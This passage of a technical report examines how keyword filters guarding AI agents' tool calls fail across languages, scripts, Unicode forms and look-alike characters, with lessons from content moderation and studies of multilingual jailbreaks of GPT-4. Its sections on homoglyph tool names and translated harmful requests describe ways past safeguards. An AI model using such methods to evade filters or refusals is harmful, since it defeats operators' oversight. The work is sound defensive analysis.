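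Translating the whole request caused many more errors. In most of the additional errors, the model understood the request and chose the right tool but filled in a value in the user's language, such as the Chinese name for New York where the tool expected "New York". This happened most often in Chinese, less in Hindi and least in Igbo, where the models more often misunderstood the request. When Luo and colleagues left the key values in English and translated only the surrounding words, most of these language errors disappeared.

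The same habit could cause a keyword filter that reads arguments to miss calls it should block. If a Chinese user asks an agent to set an account's status to "deleted", the agent may send the Chinese word, which a filter for English verbs will not recognise. A tool that accepts only English values will reject the call anyway, but one that accepts free text may carry it out. The benchmark doesn't show how many real tools accept free text.

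Using the user's language in a tool call isn't always a mistake. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) measures whether text values are in the same language as the user's request, which is nearly the opposite of the standard in *Lost in Execution*. A tool that writes a reminder for a Hindi speaker should presumably write it in Hindi, so a filter's author can't assume that all correct calls will be in English.

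Luo and colleagues tried three simple remedies: telling the model to write values in English, translating the request beforehand, and translating the values afterwards. All three reduced language errors in Chinese and Hindi, but none restored performance to the English level, partly because an accurate translation could still differ from the expected wording. For Igbo, the remedies helped little and sometimes made results worse. Translating arguments before a keyword check would probably have the same problem, since the filter might receive "erase" where its list has "delete".

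Mapping works better when the possible values are few and known in advance. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapted a customer-service benchmark to Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin. In some settings, the agent chose from translated options, and software converted each choice back to its English value before the tool ran. A check of 430 of these fixed values found no errors. The translation software handled product names as ordinary text, however, and in 2,849 of 14,890 order items (19%), the name in the order initially differed from the name in the catalogue. A company could use the same mapping for status codes and place its filter after the conversion, where every value is in English. Mapping would be less dependable for free text.

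Nguyen and colleagues also tested tool descriptions in different languages, using two models and keeping the conversation in English. The models completed an average of 68% of the tasks when all the descriptions were in English, and 55% when the descriptions were in five languages, including English. Most of the drop came with the first non-English language. Each added language also reduced the number of English descriptions, so the test can't separate the effects of these two changes.

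The size of that fall is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Nguyen and colleagues report English-only averages of 0.66 and 0.45 for the same two models. The mean of those is about 0.56, which is hard to reconcile with a starting point of 0.68. If 0.56 is the better baseline, mixing languages lowered the average very little.

A test in Arabic suggests that the user's language is the larger problem. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues, 2026) varied the language of the request and of the function definitions separately, using five open models. Accuracy fell by 5–10% on average when the request was in Arabic, whichever language the tool descriptions used. Unlike most of these researchers, Kubrak and colleagues list function names among the details they varied between English and Arabic, and the example filter would catch none of the Arabic names.

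All of these figures measure whether an agent completes its task, not a filter's recall. An agent might use `borrar_registro` correctly, and the filter would still miss it. None of these studies measured a filter's recall on tools with non-English names, so any estimate of that gap must rely on assumptions.

The benchmarks give one reason to expect guardrails to have more errors to catch outside English. In *SEATauBench*, a language model judged how often the agent made a critical error, meaning one that caused the task to fail or broke an important policy. The rate was 38% in English and 42% to 52% when everything the agent saw was in another language. But one of the most common mistakes was leaving out a required step, which a filter can't prevent because there is no call to block.

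### Weighting coverage by language

We can extend the coverage sum to several languages by working out the coverage in each one and weighting it by how often that language occurs. If *w*₁ is the share of harmful calls with names in the first language and *C*₁ is the list's coverage of those calls, then

*C* = *w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*C*ₙ,

where the weights add up to 100%. For the example company, the English coverage is the 75% from before, and the other numbers are invented. The 10% for Spanish allows for names such as `remover_usuario`.

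| Language of the name | Share of destructive calls | Coverage within the language | Contribution to recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 70% | 75% | 52.5% |
| Spanish | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| German | 10% | 0% | 0.0% |
| All | 100% | | 54.5% |

The filter still catches three quarters of the company's English calls, but its overall recall is only about 55%. Adding the five extra English words from the earlier table, from "clear" to "wipe", would raise English coverage to 92% and overall recall by about 12 percentage points. Adding a few Spanish verbs, enough to cover 80% of the Spanish calls, would raise overall recall by 14 points.

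That result depends heavily on the weights. In the GitHub sample, 0.28% of files had non-English identifiers. If Spanish names accounted for the same share of destructive calls, the same Spanish verbs would add only about 0.2 points. A vendor that writes one list for all its customers might reasonably decide that this gain isn't worth the extra false positives, and the Madrid office would then have a filter that catches one in ten Spanish deletions.

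The weights also have to reflect the languages used in tool calls, which may differ greatly from the languages employees speak. Half the staff might speak Spanish but use tools named by a team in London. A company can start by listing its own tools. This should be easier under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, whose *Key Changes* (2026) states that a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections. Finding out how often agents misuse each tool takes longer. If a company has recorded only 20 harmful calls, a 20% share for Spanish is based on four calls.

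## How scripts, word forms and look-alike characters affect matching

A keyword filter compares characters, so it can miss other forms of a word on its list. The example filter looks for "delete", "drop" and "remove" anywhere in a tool's name. It catches `delete_file` but misses `record_deletion` and `user_removal`, because "deletion" doesn't contain "delete" and "removal" doesn't contain "remove". It also blocks `list_deleterious_variants`, which a genetics laboratory might use to list harmful mutations, because "deleterious" begins with "delete".

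### Where a word begins and ends

A developer might try to prevent such false matches by matching whole words only. Regular expressions usually do this with `\b`, which stands for a word boundary, so the rule becomes `\bdelete\b`. This rule matches `delete-file` but not `delete_file`. Python's documentation defines a boundary as the point where a word character meets another kind of character or the edge of the text, and it counts underscores as word characters, along with letters and digits, so `delete_file` is a single word. The same filter can therefore work on one team's tools and fail on another's because the teams punctuate names differently.

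Other common engines, the programs that run these patterns, treat underscores the same way but differ on letters outside the English alphabet. According to RexEgg's reference guide *Regex Boundaries and Delimiters*, JavaScript counts only unaccented Latin letters, digits and underscores as word characters, while Java and Python 3 count letters from every script. A whole-word rule for the Russian "удалить" ("delete") therefore matches the phrase "удалить файл" ("delete the file") in Python but not in JavaScript. A whole-word rule for the Spanish "borrar" ("delete") matches part of "borrará" ("will delete") in JavaScript, where "á" doesn't count as part of the word, but not in Python. Copying a tested rule into a different system can therefore change what it catches.

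Some engines offer a more elaborate word boundary based on the rules of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems. But this version also treats `one_word` as a single word, according to Regular-Expressions.info.

Programmers also join words with capitals, as in `deleteFile`, which is called camel case. A filter can split such a name wherever a lowercase letter is followed by a capital, but it must do this before converting the text to lowercase. It needs another rule for runs of capitals, so that `purgeHTTPLog` becomes "purge", "HTTP" and "Log". Nothing marks the join in `deletefile`, so a filter can find "delete" only by searching inside the word.

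### Missing spaces, compounds and endings

Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, as Microsoft's *Text boundaries* explains. If a filter checks arguments for the Chinese word 删除 ("delete"), a whole-word rule in Python misses it in 删除文件 ("delete file"), because all four characters are letters with no boundary between them. Searching for 删除 anywhere in the argument catches it, but the same method is riskier in Thai, where "ลบ" ("delete") also occurs inside "หลบ" ("dodge").

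Software can use a dictionary to split text into words. One such program, according to its manual, HexDocs' *Unicode.String.DictionaryBreak*, collects every dictionary word that could start at a given point in the text. If there are several, it looks three words ahead and picks the one that gives the best overall split. Trade terms missing from the dictionary could still make it split the text incorrectly.

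German puts spaces between words but writes compounds as single words. A whole-word rule for "löschen" ("delete") misses "Datenlöschung" ("data deletion") and "Löschauftrag" ("deletion order"). The stem "lösch" catches both, but it also matches "Feuerlöscher" ("fire extinguisher") and "Löschpapier" ("blotting paper"), which have nothing to do with deletion.

Verb endings cause similar trouble. Spanish "borrar" ("to delete") has forms such as "borra", "borre" and "borrado". The stem "borr" matches all three but misses "bórralo" ("delete it"), because adding the pronoun puts an accent on the first vowel.

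Turkish builds words by adding one ending after another to a stem. From "sil" ("delete") come "siliyor" ("is deleting"), "silindi" ("was deleted") and "silinecek" ("will be deleted"). "Silme" can mean either "deletion" or "don't delete", so a filter that blocks it may stop an agent from passing on an instruction to keep a file. The Unicode Consortium says in its rules for finding word boundaries that spell-checkers for languages like this need much more sophisticated algorithms. A keyword filter similarly needs either a list of every form of each verb or software that reduces words to their stems.

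### Capital letters in Turkish

Most filters ignore case, but the pairing of capital and small letters depends on the language. English pairs "i" with "I", while Turkish has a dotted letter (i, İ) and a dotless one (ı, I). The Turkish rules in the Unicode Consortium's *tr_Lower.txt* therefore turn a capital "I" into "ı". If a computer applies them to an English tool name, `WIPE_DISK` becomes `wıpe_dısk`, and a filter for "wipe" misses it. This problem doesn't affect the three words in the example filter, because they happen to contain no "i".

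Programs can avoid mismatches between upper and lower case with case folding, which converts all the case variants of a letter to one common form before comparing text. The Unicode Consortium's *Case Mappings* describes a default version that ignores language and an optional setting for Turkish and Azerbaijani. Neither works for every Turkish text. The keyword "sil" ("delete") is normally capitalized as "SİL", which matches only under the Turkish setting. If a tool name is limited to unaccented letters, a programmer has to write `KAYIT_SIL` ("delete record"), which matches only under the default. A company in Istanbul could compare names both ways and block any name that matches under either setting.

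Case folding also differs from lowercasing. The German word "schließen" ("close", as in closing an account) contains an ß, which usually becomes SS in capitals. UnicodeFYI's online glossary entry *Case Folding* shows that Python's folding function turns ß into "ss", while its lowercasing function leaves ß unchanged. Of the two, only folding makes "schließen" match "SCHLIESSEN".

### One letter stored in two ways

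A computer can store "ö" as a single character or as an "o" followed by a separate mark for the two dots. The two forms look identical on a screen, but a plain comparison treats them as different, so a filter that lists "löschen" in one form misses it in the other. This can happen without any intent to deceive. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Normalization* notes that Apple's HFS+ file system stores file names in the separated form, while most people's keyboards produce the single character.

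Normalisation converts such variants to one form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four normalisation forms, of which NFC and NFKC matter most for filters. NFC merges only sequences that represent the same character and should always look the same, generally into the single-character version. NFKC also merges variants that differ in style, width or position.

| Difference between two texts | After NFC | After NFKC |
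|---|---|---|
| ö as one character, or as o plus a mark | Merged | Merged |
| The ohm sign and the Greek letter omega | Merged | Merged |
| Full-width and ordinary letters | Distinct | Merged |
| The joined character "ﬁ", or f plus i | Distinct | Merged |
| Superscript 5 and ordinary 5 | Distinct | Merged |
| Capital and small letters | Distinct | Distinct |
| é and e | Distinct | Distinct |
| ö and oe | Distinct | Distinct |
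| Latin a and the similar Cyrillic letter | Distinct | Distinct |

A German programmer restricted to unaccented letters may well name a tool `datensatz_loeschen` ("delete record"). Unicode normalization won't match "loeschen" to the keyword "löschen", and removing the dots from the keyword gives "loschen", which doesn't match either, so the list needs a separate entry for "loeschen".

The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text because it can erase distinctions that matter, for instance by turning 2⁵ into 25. A filter should therefore normalise a copy for comparison and leave the user's text unchanged. None of the normalisation forms changes text made up entirely of ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and symbols. Normalisation therefore doesn't affect tool names that follow the Model Context Protocol's recommendation, and it matters mainly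 for arguments, for file names and for tool names that don't follow it.

### Names that imitate other names

Someone may also deliberately use look-alike characters to make one name resemble another. A person reading an approval prompt then sees what looks like a familiar tool name, but the string doesn't match anything on the filter's list. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) sets out three defences.

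A system can restrict which characters names may contain. The strictest level in the standard allows only ASCII. Names that follow the Model Context Protocol's rule already meet this restriction, but the rule is optional, so a company that wants this protection has to reject non-ASCII names. A looser profile permits letters from widely used scripts and excludes rare, obsolete and normally invisible characters. In some languages, excluding invisible characters makes different words identical. In the standard's Persian example, the same letters mean "names of" without an invisible character and "a letter" with it.

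A second check rejects names that mix scripts. It looks up which scripts each character belongs to and tests whether all the characters share at least one. Digits and underscores count as belonging to every script, and Japanese counts as one writing system even though it combines several scripts. The check can block legitimate names, such as a Russian company's `экспорт_PDF` ("export PDF"), though testing each part of the name separately would allow that one. No test for mixed scripts can detect a name that resembles an English word but is written entirely in one script.

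For those cases, the standard compares look-alikes directly. It reduces each name to a "skeleton" by separating accents from letters, dropping characters that are normally invisible, and replacing each remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group. Two names *X* and *Y* are confusable if

skeleton(*X*) = skeleton(*Y*).

Comparing skeletons works best against a list of trusted tools. If a new tool has the same skeleton as an approved one but different characters, the system can hold it for a person to inspect. Because tool names can change after installation, the system should repeat the check whenever it fetches a new tool list.

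The Unicode Consortium says the skeleton should not be used as a cleaned-up version of a name. The digit 1 and the small letter l look alike, so the skeleton of `job_17` is `job_l7`. A filter that converted tool names to skeletons but left its keywords unchanged could miss words it used to catch.

The comparison can also be too broad. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the standard groups all three. It also treats the dotted and dotless "i" as equivalent, although they are different letters in Turkish. According to the standard, a system that flags every name that could have a look-alike in another script is likely to flag many legitimate names, especially in Latin and Cyrillic. Comparing names only against those of approved tools should produce far fewer false alarms.

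### What looser matching costs

Searching for keywords anywhere in a name avoids most boundary problems, but short keywords then match unrelated words. The Turkish "sil" occurs in "silent", and "rm" occurs in "confirm". The next table compares three case-insensitive methods of filtering for "delete", "drop", "rm" and "sil", using tool names invented to show the differences.

| Tool name | Deletes data? | Whole word with `\b` | Split into words first | Anywhere in the name |
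|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_file` | Yes | Missed | Blocked | Blocked |
| `delete-file` | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `deleteFile` | Yes | Missed | Blocked | Blocked |
| `deletefile` | Yes | Missed | Missed | Blocked |
| `dosya_sil` ("delete file") | Yes | Missed | Blocked | Blocked |
| `show_dropdown` | No | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| `showDropDown` | No | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
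| `confirm_order` | No | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| `set_silent_mode` | No | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

Splitting names into words before matching catches four of the five destructive tools and wrongly blocks one harmless tool. Searching anywhere in the name catches all five but also blocks all four harmless tools. How much this difference matters depends on how often the agent calls each tool. Suppose that in 1,000 calls, two delete something through `dosya_sil` and 30 use `set_silent_mode`. Searching for "sil" anywhere blocks all 32 calls, and only 6% of those blocks are correct. Splitting first blocks only the two deletions.

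In Turkish, a whole-word match on the stem misses many forms. A compromise is to match "sil" ("delete") only at the start of a word, which catches "silindi" ("was deleted") and allows "basil" but still blocks "silent" and "silver". Even the longer "silindi" matches the start of "silindir" ("cylinder"), so a company that sells engine parts would get false matches. Listing the verb's forms as whole words avoids these errors but makes the list much longer.

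Exceptions for known harmless words can help too, as long as each exception covers only that word. If "dropdown" exempts an entire name, `drop_dropdown_table` gets through.

### A procedure for normalising names

The order of these repairs matters, since some of them destroy information that others need. A reasonable sequence for a filter that checks tool names and arguments is:

1. Decode the text and assemble it in full, including any prefix the application adds. Joining two normalised pieces can produce text that is no longer normalised.
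2. Keep the original and convert a copy to NFC.
3. For tool names and other identifiers, check the permitted characters and the mix of scripts, and compare skeletons with those of approved tools. Hold any name that fails, or that NFKC would change. Doing this before any further conversion keeps unusual characters visible.
4. For free text in arguments, apply NFKC to the comparison copy if the filter needs to match stylistic variants.
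5. Split names at underscores, hyphens, dots and changes of case. Use a dictionary for text in languages without spaces.
6. Fold case, then apply the chosen normalisation form again. For Turkish, compare the results of both folding settings.
7. Compare each word with a list of the relevant verb forms and compounds in each language, after putting the list through the same conversions.

A developer should test the whole sequence on the company's real tool names, including harmless ones, and repeat the test after updates. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that normalising existing characters will give the same result in later versions. Its look-alike data can change, however, and a system then has to recalculate its stored skeletons.

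This procedure fixes misses caused by underscores, camel case, capital letters and accented letters that can be encoded in two ways. With good word lists, it also covers many inflected forms and compounds. It can't match "delete" with "purge" or "borrar" unless somebody adds those words, and it doesn't help with SAP's LVORM field or the queries inside `execute_sql`.

The earlier coverage sum assumed that a filter recognises every listed word whenever it appears. If *C* is the share of harmful calls that use a listed word in some form, and *m* is the share of those that the filter recognises, then

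recall = *C* × *m*.

With the invented coverage of 75%, a filter that matches only 80% of the listed words in its input has a recall of 60%. Perfect normalisation would raise recall to 75%, and raising it further would require adding words or using a different kind of check.

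## What word lists missed in content moderation

Websites and social media companies were filtering text by keyword long before anyone used denylists to restrict AI agents, and they have had to do it in many more languages. They make the same two kinds of mistake: missing harmful posts, which platform researchers call under-enforcement, and removing harmless ones, which they call over-enforcement.

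### A word list with no reviewers

The clearest figures come from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of hundreds of millions of English web pages for training language models, because a word list alone determined which pages were excluded as offensive. The filter dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of obscenities and sexual terms. The list was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting such words as people typed.

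Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without the word-list filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, holding 31% of those pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Not all of the remaining 69% were removed by mistake, since C4's creators also wanted to exclude hateful language, but they presumably didn't mean to exclude medical pages.

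Dodge and colleagues also used software to estimate which variety of English each page was written in.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---:|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The software had learned these varieties from tweets and US census data, so its labels describe a page's wording and may be wrong about its author. Some of the removed pages really were obscene, but a gap of nearly seven to one is hard to explain by obscenity alone. Dodge and colleagues point out that some listed words are much less offensive when members of a group use them about themselves. The gap isn't visible in the overall removal rate. Pages in African American English made up only 0.07% of those that remained, so the overall rate would be about 8% however the list treated them.

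Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a small sample of removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

The removed pages were unusually long. The list cut 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so a removed page had about 1,400 tokens on average, compared with about 430 for a page that stayed. Length makes accidental matches more likely. If each word has a chance *q* of matching the list by accident, a text of *n* words has at least one match with probability

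1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 4% for 400 words and 13% for 1,400. An agent's filter has the same problem if it scans whole emails or documents in a call's arguments, but the problem is much smaller if it scans only tool names.

Dodge and colleagues note that people can write hateful or lewd text without using any listed word, but they didn't measure how much offensive text the list missed. They recommend against using blocklists to build training data.

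### How platforms combine lists, classifiers and people

Platforms usually combine word lists with other checks. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a comparison of four languages for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), lists three automated tools: keyword filters, trained classifiers, and software that recognises copies of banned images. Human moderators, mostly employed by outside contractors, review posts and label examples to train the automated tools.

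Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses classifiers to find posts that break its rules, and people review some of the harder cases. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), a reply to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, describes this process. Meta prioritizes posts for review by how serious the suspected violation is, how widely the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The reviewers' decisions then help train the classifiers and update Meta's lists of known violating content.

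This arrangement can spread mistakes as well as correct them. If reviewers misread a dialect, the classifier learns from their errors. Reviewers also have little time to think. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, or roughly one every 30 to 40 seconds over eight hours.

Companies spread these resources unevenly across languages. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge posts from the Gulf, in a less familiar dialect. Contractors in East Africa hired mostly Kenyans to moderate Swahili, although Tanzania has more Swahili speakers. Some moderators in the Tamil study read posts that software had translated into English, without being told the original language. One company representative said the company sometimes translated posts in Quechua, a group of Indigenous South American languages, into Spanish for review. A word list applied after that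 translation can catch an insult only if the software translates it correctly.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

During the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the preceding weeks. On peak days, cases rose as much as tenfold. BSR, a consultancy that Meta commissioned, studied the results in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), using internal data, individual cases and interviews.

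BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's automated systems also flagged potential violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. BSR attributed much of this difference to the Arabic classifier and to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, which follow US legal lists that focus disproportionately on groups identifying as Muslim. It suggested two other possible causes for Meta to investigate: more classifier errors in Palestinian Arabic, and posts going to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Wrong removals also left users with a "strike" that could make their other posts harder to find, and it stayed unless they appealed successfully.

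Missed harmful posts were a bigger problem in Hebrew than in Arabic, mainly because Meta lacked a Hebrew classifier and staff. But in both languages, Meta both missed harmful posts and removed harmless ones. Some Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis stayed up, and some Israeli users had harmless posts removed.

One of the errors came directly from a word list. An employee of a Meta contractor added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. The software worked as designed, but the keyword was only part of the group's name, and far more people used it for the mosque.

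BSR's evidence isn't enough to calculate a recall or false-positive rate for either language, because nobody had counted how many posts in each language broke the rules. Without that count, a difference in removal rates could reflect a difference in violations, in accuracy, or in both. If 2% of posts in one language and 1% in another were violations, an equally accurate system would remove about twice as large a share in the first. BSR therefore relied on individual cases and staff accounts as well as totals. Together they support its conclusion about the direction of the errors, but the size of the errors remains unknown.

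Meta has since changed several of these practices. By June 2023, it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech (Meta, 2023). It had also decided to add software that recognises Arabic dialects, and was still developing a way to send posts to reviewers who know them. Contractors could no longer add keywords without approval from internal experts. By its own account, Meta knew of no comparable blocklist error since that change.

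### One word with several meanings

Meta blocked #AlAqsa by accident, but its restriction of "shaheed" was deliberate. Meta removed posts that used the Arabic word, often translated as "martyr", for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, but allowed posts that used it for other people. According to the Oversight Board's March 2024 opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms.

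Meta treated every use of "shaheed" for a person on its list of dangerous individuals as praise. People also use the word for victims of attacks, soldiers and people who die in accidents. It is a personal name in some communities, and many languages besides Arabic have borrowed it. Meta's rule made no exception for news reports or neutral discussion, so it covered a government press release announcing a listed person's death and a complaint about the condition of a road named after a listed person.

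The Board distinguishes two ways this rule removed harmless posts. Some posts broke the rule as written but didn't praise anybody, as in the road example. Others didn't break it but were easy to remove by mistake. For example, a family might call a relative "shaheed" while naming and condemning the listed person who killed them. Better software could prevent the mistaken removals, but the others would continue until Meta changed the rule.

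After the Hamas-led attacks of October 2023, researchers working for the Board examined more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. This shows how often people use the word without praising violence, but it doesn't measure the rule's false-positive rate, because the researchers couldn't see posts that Meta had already removed and most of the posts they saw didn't mention a listed person or group.

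There was also a case for keeping the rule, since a simple rule is easier to apply consistently to billions of posts and terrorist organisations do use "shaheed" to glorify people who commit violence. Some Board members thought the risk of recruitment justified a complete ban on using the word for listed people. Others in the minority wanted caution because nobody had good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals. The majority found no research showing that the word caused violence, and gave more weight to the effect on Arabic speakers and Muslims.

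The Board recommended that Meta remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" if it also showed a weapon, expressed an intention to carry or use one, or referred to an attack on Meta's list. Meta could also remove the post for breaking another rule, such as the ban on glorifying violence. News reports and neutral discussion would be exempt. Some experts proposed using the word to send posts to a reviewer, but never to remove them automatically.

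Meta had suggested six signs of violence, including military language and references to looting. It tested the Board's list of three on real posts before accepting it in July 2024. Meta concluded that the shorter list caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, but gave no error rates. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that, after the change, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. The increase is consistent with fewer wrongful removals, but news events could also have changed how often people used the word, and the count doesn't separate harmless posts from harmful ones.

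### Four languages with little training data

Standard Arabic and Hebrew had at least some dedicated tools by 2023. The CDT comparison by Elswah and colleagues covers four low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training models: Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. They interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and they surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries between April 2024 and March 2025.

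Among Tamil respondents, 58% said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, compared with 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Swahili. These figures don't show how many removals were wrong. Some respondents said they had broken the rules, and this was a main explanation among Swahili users. The survey also doesn't show whether a keyword filter, a classifier or a person made each decision.

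Interviews gave better evidence of harmful posts that platforms missed. Former Quechua moderators described abusive posts that stayed up because the terms had no Spanish equivalent, so no written rule clearly covered them. Tamil users reported well-known slurs that platforms left up while removing words with similar connotations in other languages. Some Quechua speakers said posts were less likely to be moderated in Quechua than in Spanish. Many Quechua speakers use both languages, which may explain why the group reported both frequent removals and a lack of moderation.

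Translating a policy or word list didn't solve the problem. Moderators had to apply rules translated from English to Spanish to Quechua, including offensive terms that meant little in Quechua. In the Tamil study, the gap was in the policy itself, because some US-based platforms didn't list caste as a protected characteristic in their harassment rules. Adding Tamil vocabulary would not have been enough.

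Even within one language, the same word may need different treatment in different countries. TikTok allowed Kenyan users to post about khat, a plant people chew as a stimulant, but banned such posts from Tanzania. A Swahili word list that was the same for both countries would be wrong for one of them.

Spelling and grammar make matching harder still. Quechua spelling varies, even within a dialect, and Tamil and Arabic speakers often write in Latin letters or mix in English or French. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of the same four languages, found that text-processing methods designed for English cause critical errors when applied to these languages, partly because their words take more forms. Users also change spellings on purpose when they expect a filter to remove a post. Users who did this in Tamil still reported removals and account suspensions, and the interviews don't show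 how often the changed spellings got past the filter.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead relied mainly on human moderators and assigned them posts from their own countries. Elswah and colleagues found that its users were highly satisfied. But JamiiForums has only about three million users, and the researchers doubt that much larger platforms could easily copy its method.

More recent evidence suggests the gap persists in Quechua. Thakur (2026) studied abuse of Quechua women influencers on TikTok and YouTube during 2025 and concluded that the platforms' AI tools perform worse in Quechua. Today's language models cover far more languages than the classifiers of 2021 did, but a platform still needs test examples in Quechua to find out what its system misses.

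### Accuracy figures by language

Outsiders rarely get the figures they need to compare moderation accuracy across languages. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish its classifiers' accuracy in a form that allowed comparison across languages or regions, and named precision and recall as useful measures. It warned that a system with good average results can do badly on one kind of content, such as posts containing "shaheed".

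Meta replied that it had begun measuring accuracy separately for different types of violation within its policy on dangerous organisations. It declined to publish results by language or region, citing unspecified limitations. SMEX, a digital rights group, says the company also refuses to disclose which terms it bans outright. Without the list of banned terms or the error rates, a researcher can't easily tell whether a keyword caused a post's removal.

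The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report their moderation staff and accuracy indicators for each official EU language. This helps people compare moderation in languages such as German and Polish. The requirement doesn't cover Arabic, Hebrew, Swahili, Tamil or Quechua, which are not official EU languages. The number of moderators for a language also gives little information about dialects, as the Tunisian moderators' experience shows.

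### What carries over to agents

An agent developer can repeat the #AlAqsa mistake by adding a keyword that has an innocent use elsewhere in the company, as "drop" does in `schedule_drop`. A company can test each proposed keyword on its existing tools and a month of past calls before the keyword starts blocking anything, whereas a platform can't list future posts. The C4 audit is a reason to check the results by department and language too, since a small group may get most of the false positives and the average wouldn't show it.

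A filter for agents could also adapt the Board's solution for "shaheed" by blocking a tool with "delete" in its name only if the call would affect the live database, not a test copy. This would prevent many false positives but could reduce recall. Suppose the original filter catches 75% of harmful calls, and 90% of those affect the live database. The narrower rule would catch 67.5% of harmful calls. Sending the other matches to a person could recover some of the loss, but perhaps not much, since Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt they see.

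Evidence about deliberate misspellings is less relevant to tool names. Social media users sometimes change a word to get past a filter, but the programmer who named `borrar_registro` had no reason to do that. The moderation studies therefore can't provide a miss rate for ordinary foreign tool names.

A larger difference is that a post does harm through what it means to readers. People who know Arabic well can disagree about whether a particular use of "shaheed" praises violence, and the Board was divided over the rule. Software can often determine what an agent's action does, for instance by counting the records a deletion would remove, though the count may still not show whether the user wanted them removed. When an agent sends an email or publishes a post, the harm again depends on the reader, so the moderation evidence applies directly.

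Mistakes also have different consequences in content moderation and in agent guardrails. Users can report a harmful post that a filter missed, as about two thirds of the CDT survey's respondents had done, and the platform can then take it down. If a filter misses a harmful deletion by an agent, people may not notice until they need the data, and by then there may be no backup to restore it from.

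## How models' refusals change with language

When the example filter misses a call to `borrar_registro`, the call deletes the records unless another check stops it. Some companies run a separate guard model that judges the agent's text or actions. Without one, the only check left may be the agent's own model, which can refuse to make the call. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but most of this training has been in English.

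Refusals mainly protect against misuse, such as a user asking for something harmful, and do much less to prevent accidents. A model has no reason to refuse an employee who asks it to "clean up old branches", but it may then delete the wrong ones.

### The 2023 findings

In 2023, two groups of researchers found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, refused harmful requests much less reliably in some languages than in English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages and sorted GPT-4's answers by whether it engaged, refused, or gave an unclear reply.

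| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |

The 79% figure often quoted from this paper counts a request as successful if GPT-4 engaged with it in at least one of the last four languages in the table, so it applies to an attacker who can try all four. The rate in any single language was much lower.

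Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, also considered ordinary users who might get unsafe answers without trying to. They had native speakers translate 315 prompts into nine languages, creating a collection called MultiJail. The model then behind ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English prompts and an average of 10.19% in the other languages. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.95% and 5.96%. GPT-4's rate in Bengali was 12.7%, close to the 13.27% that Yong and colleagues found with different prompts.

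Deng and colleagues also narrowed the gap by training ChatGPT's model further on 500 examples in ten languages, which cut its average unsafe rate outside English from 10.19% to 3.95%. But when they increased the share of safety examples, the model became less accurate on ordinary tasks.

### Models that are least safe in English

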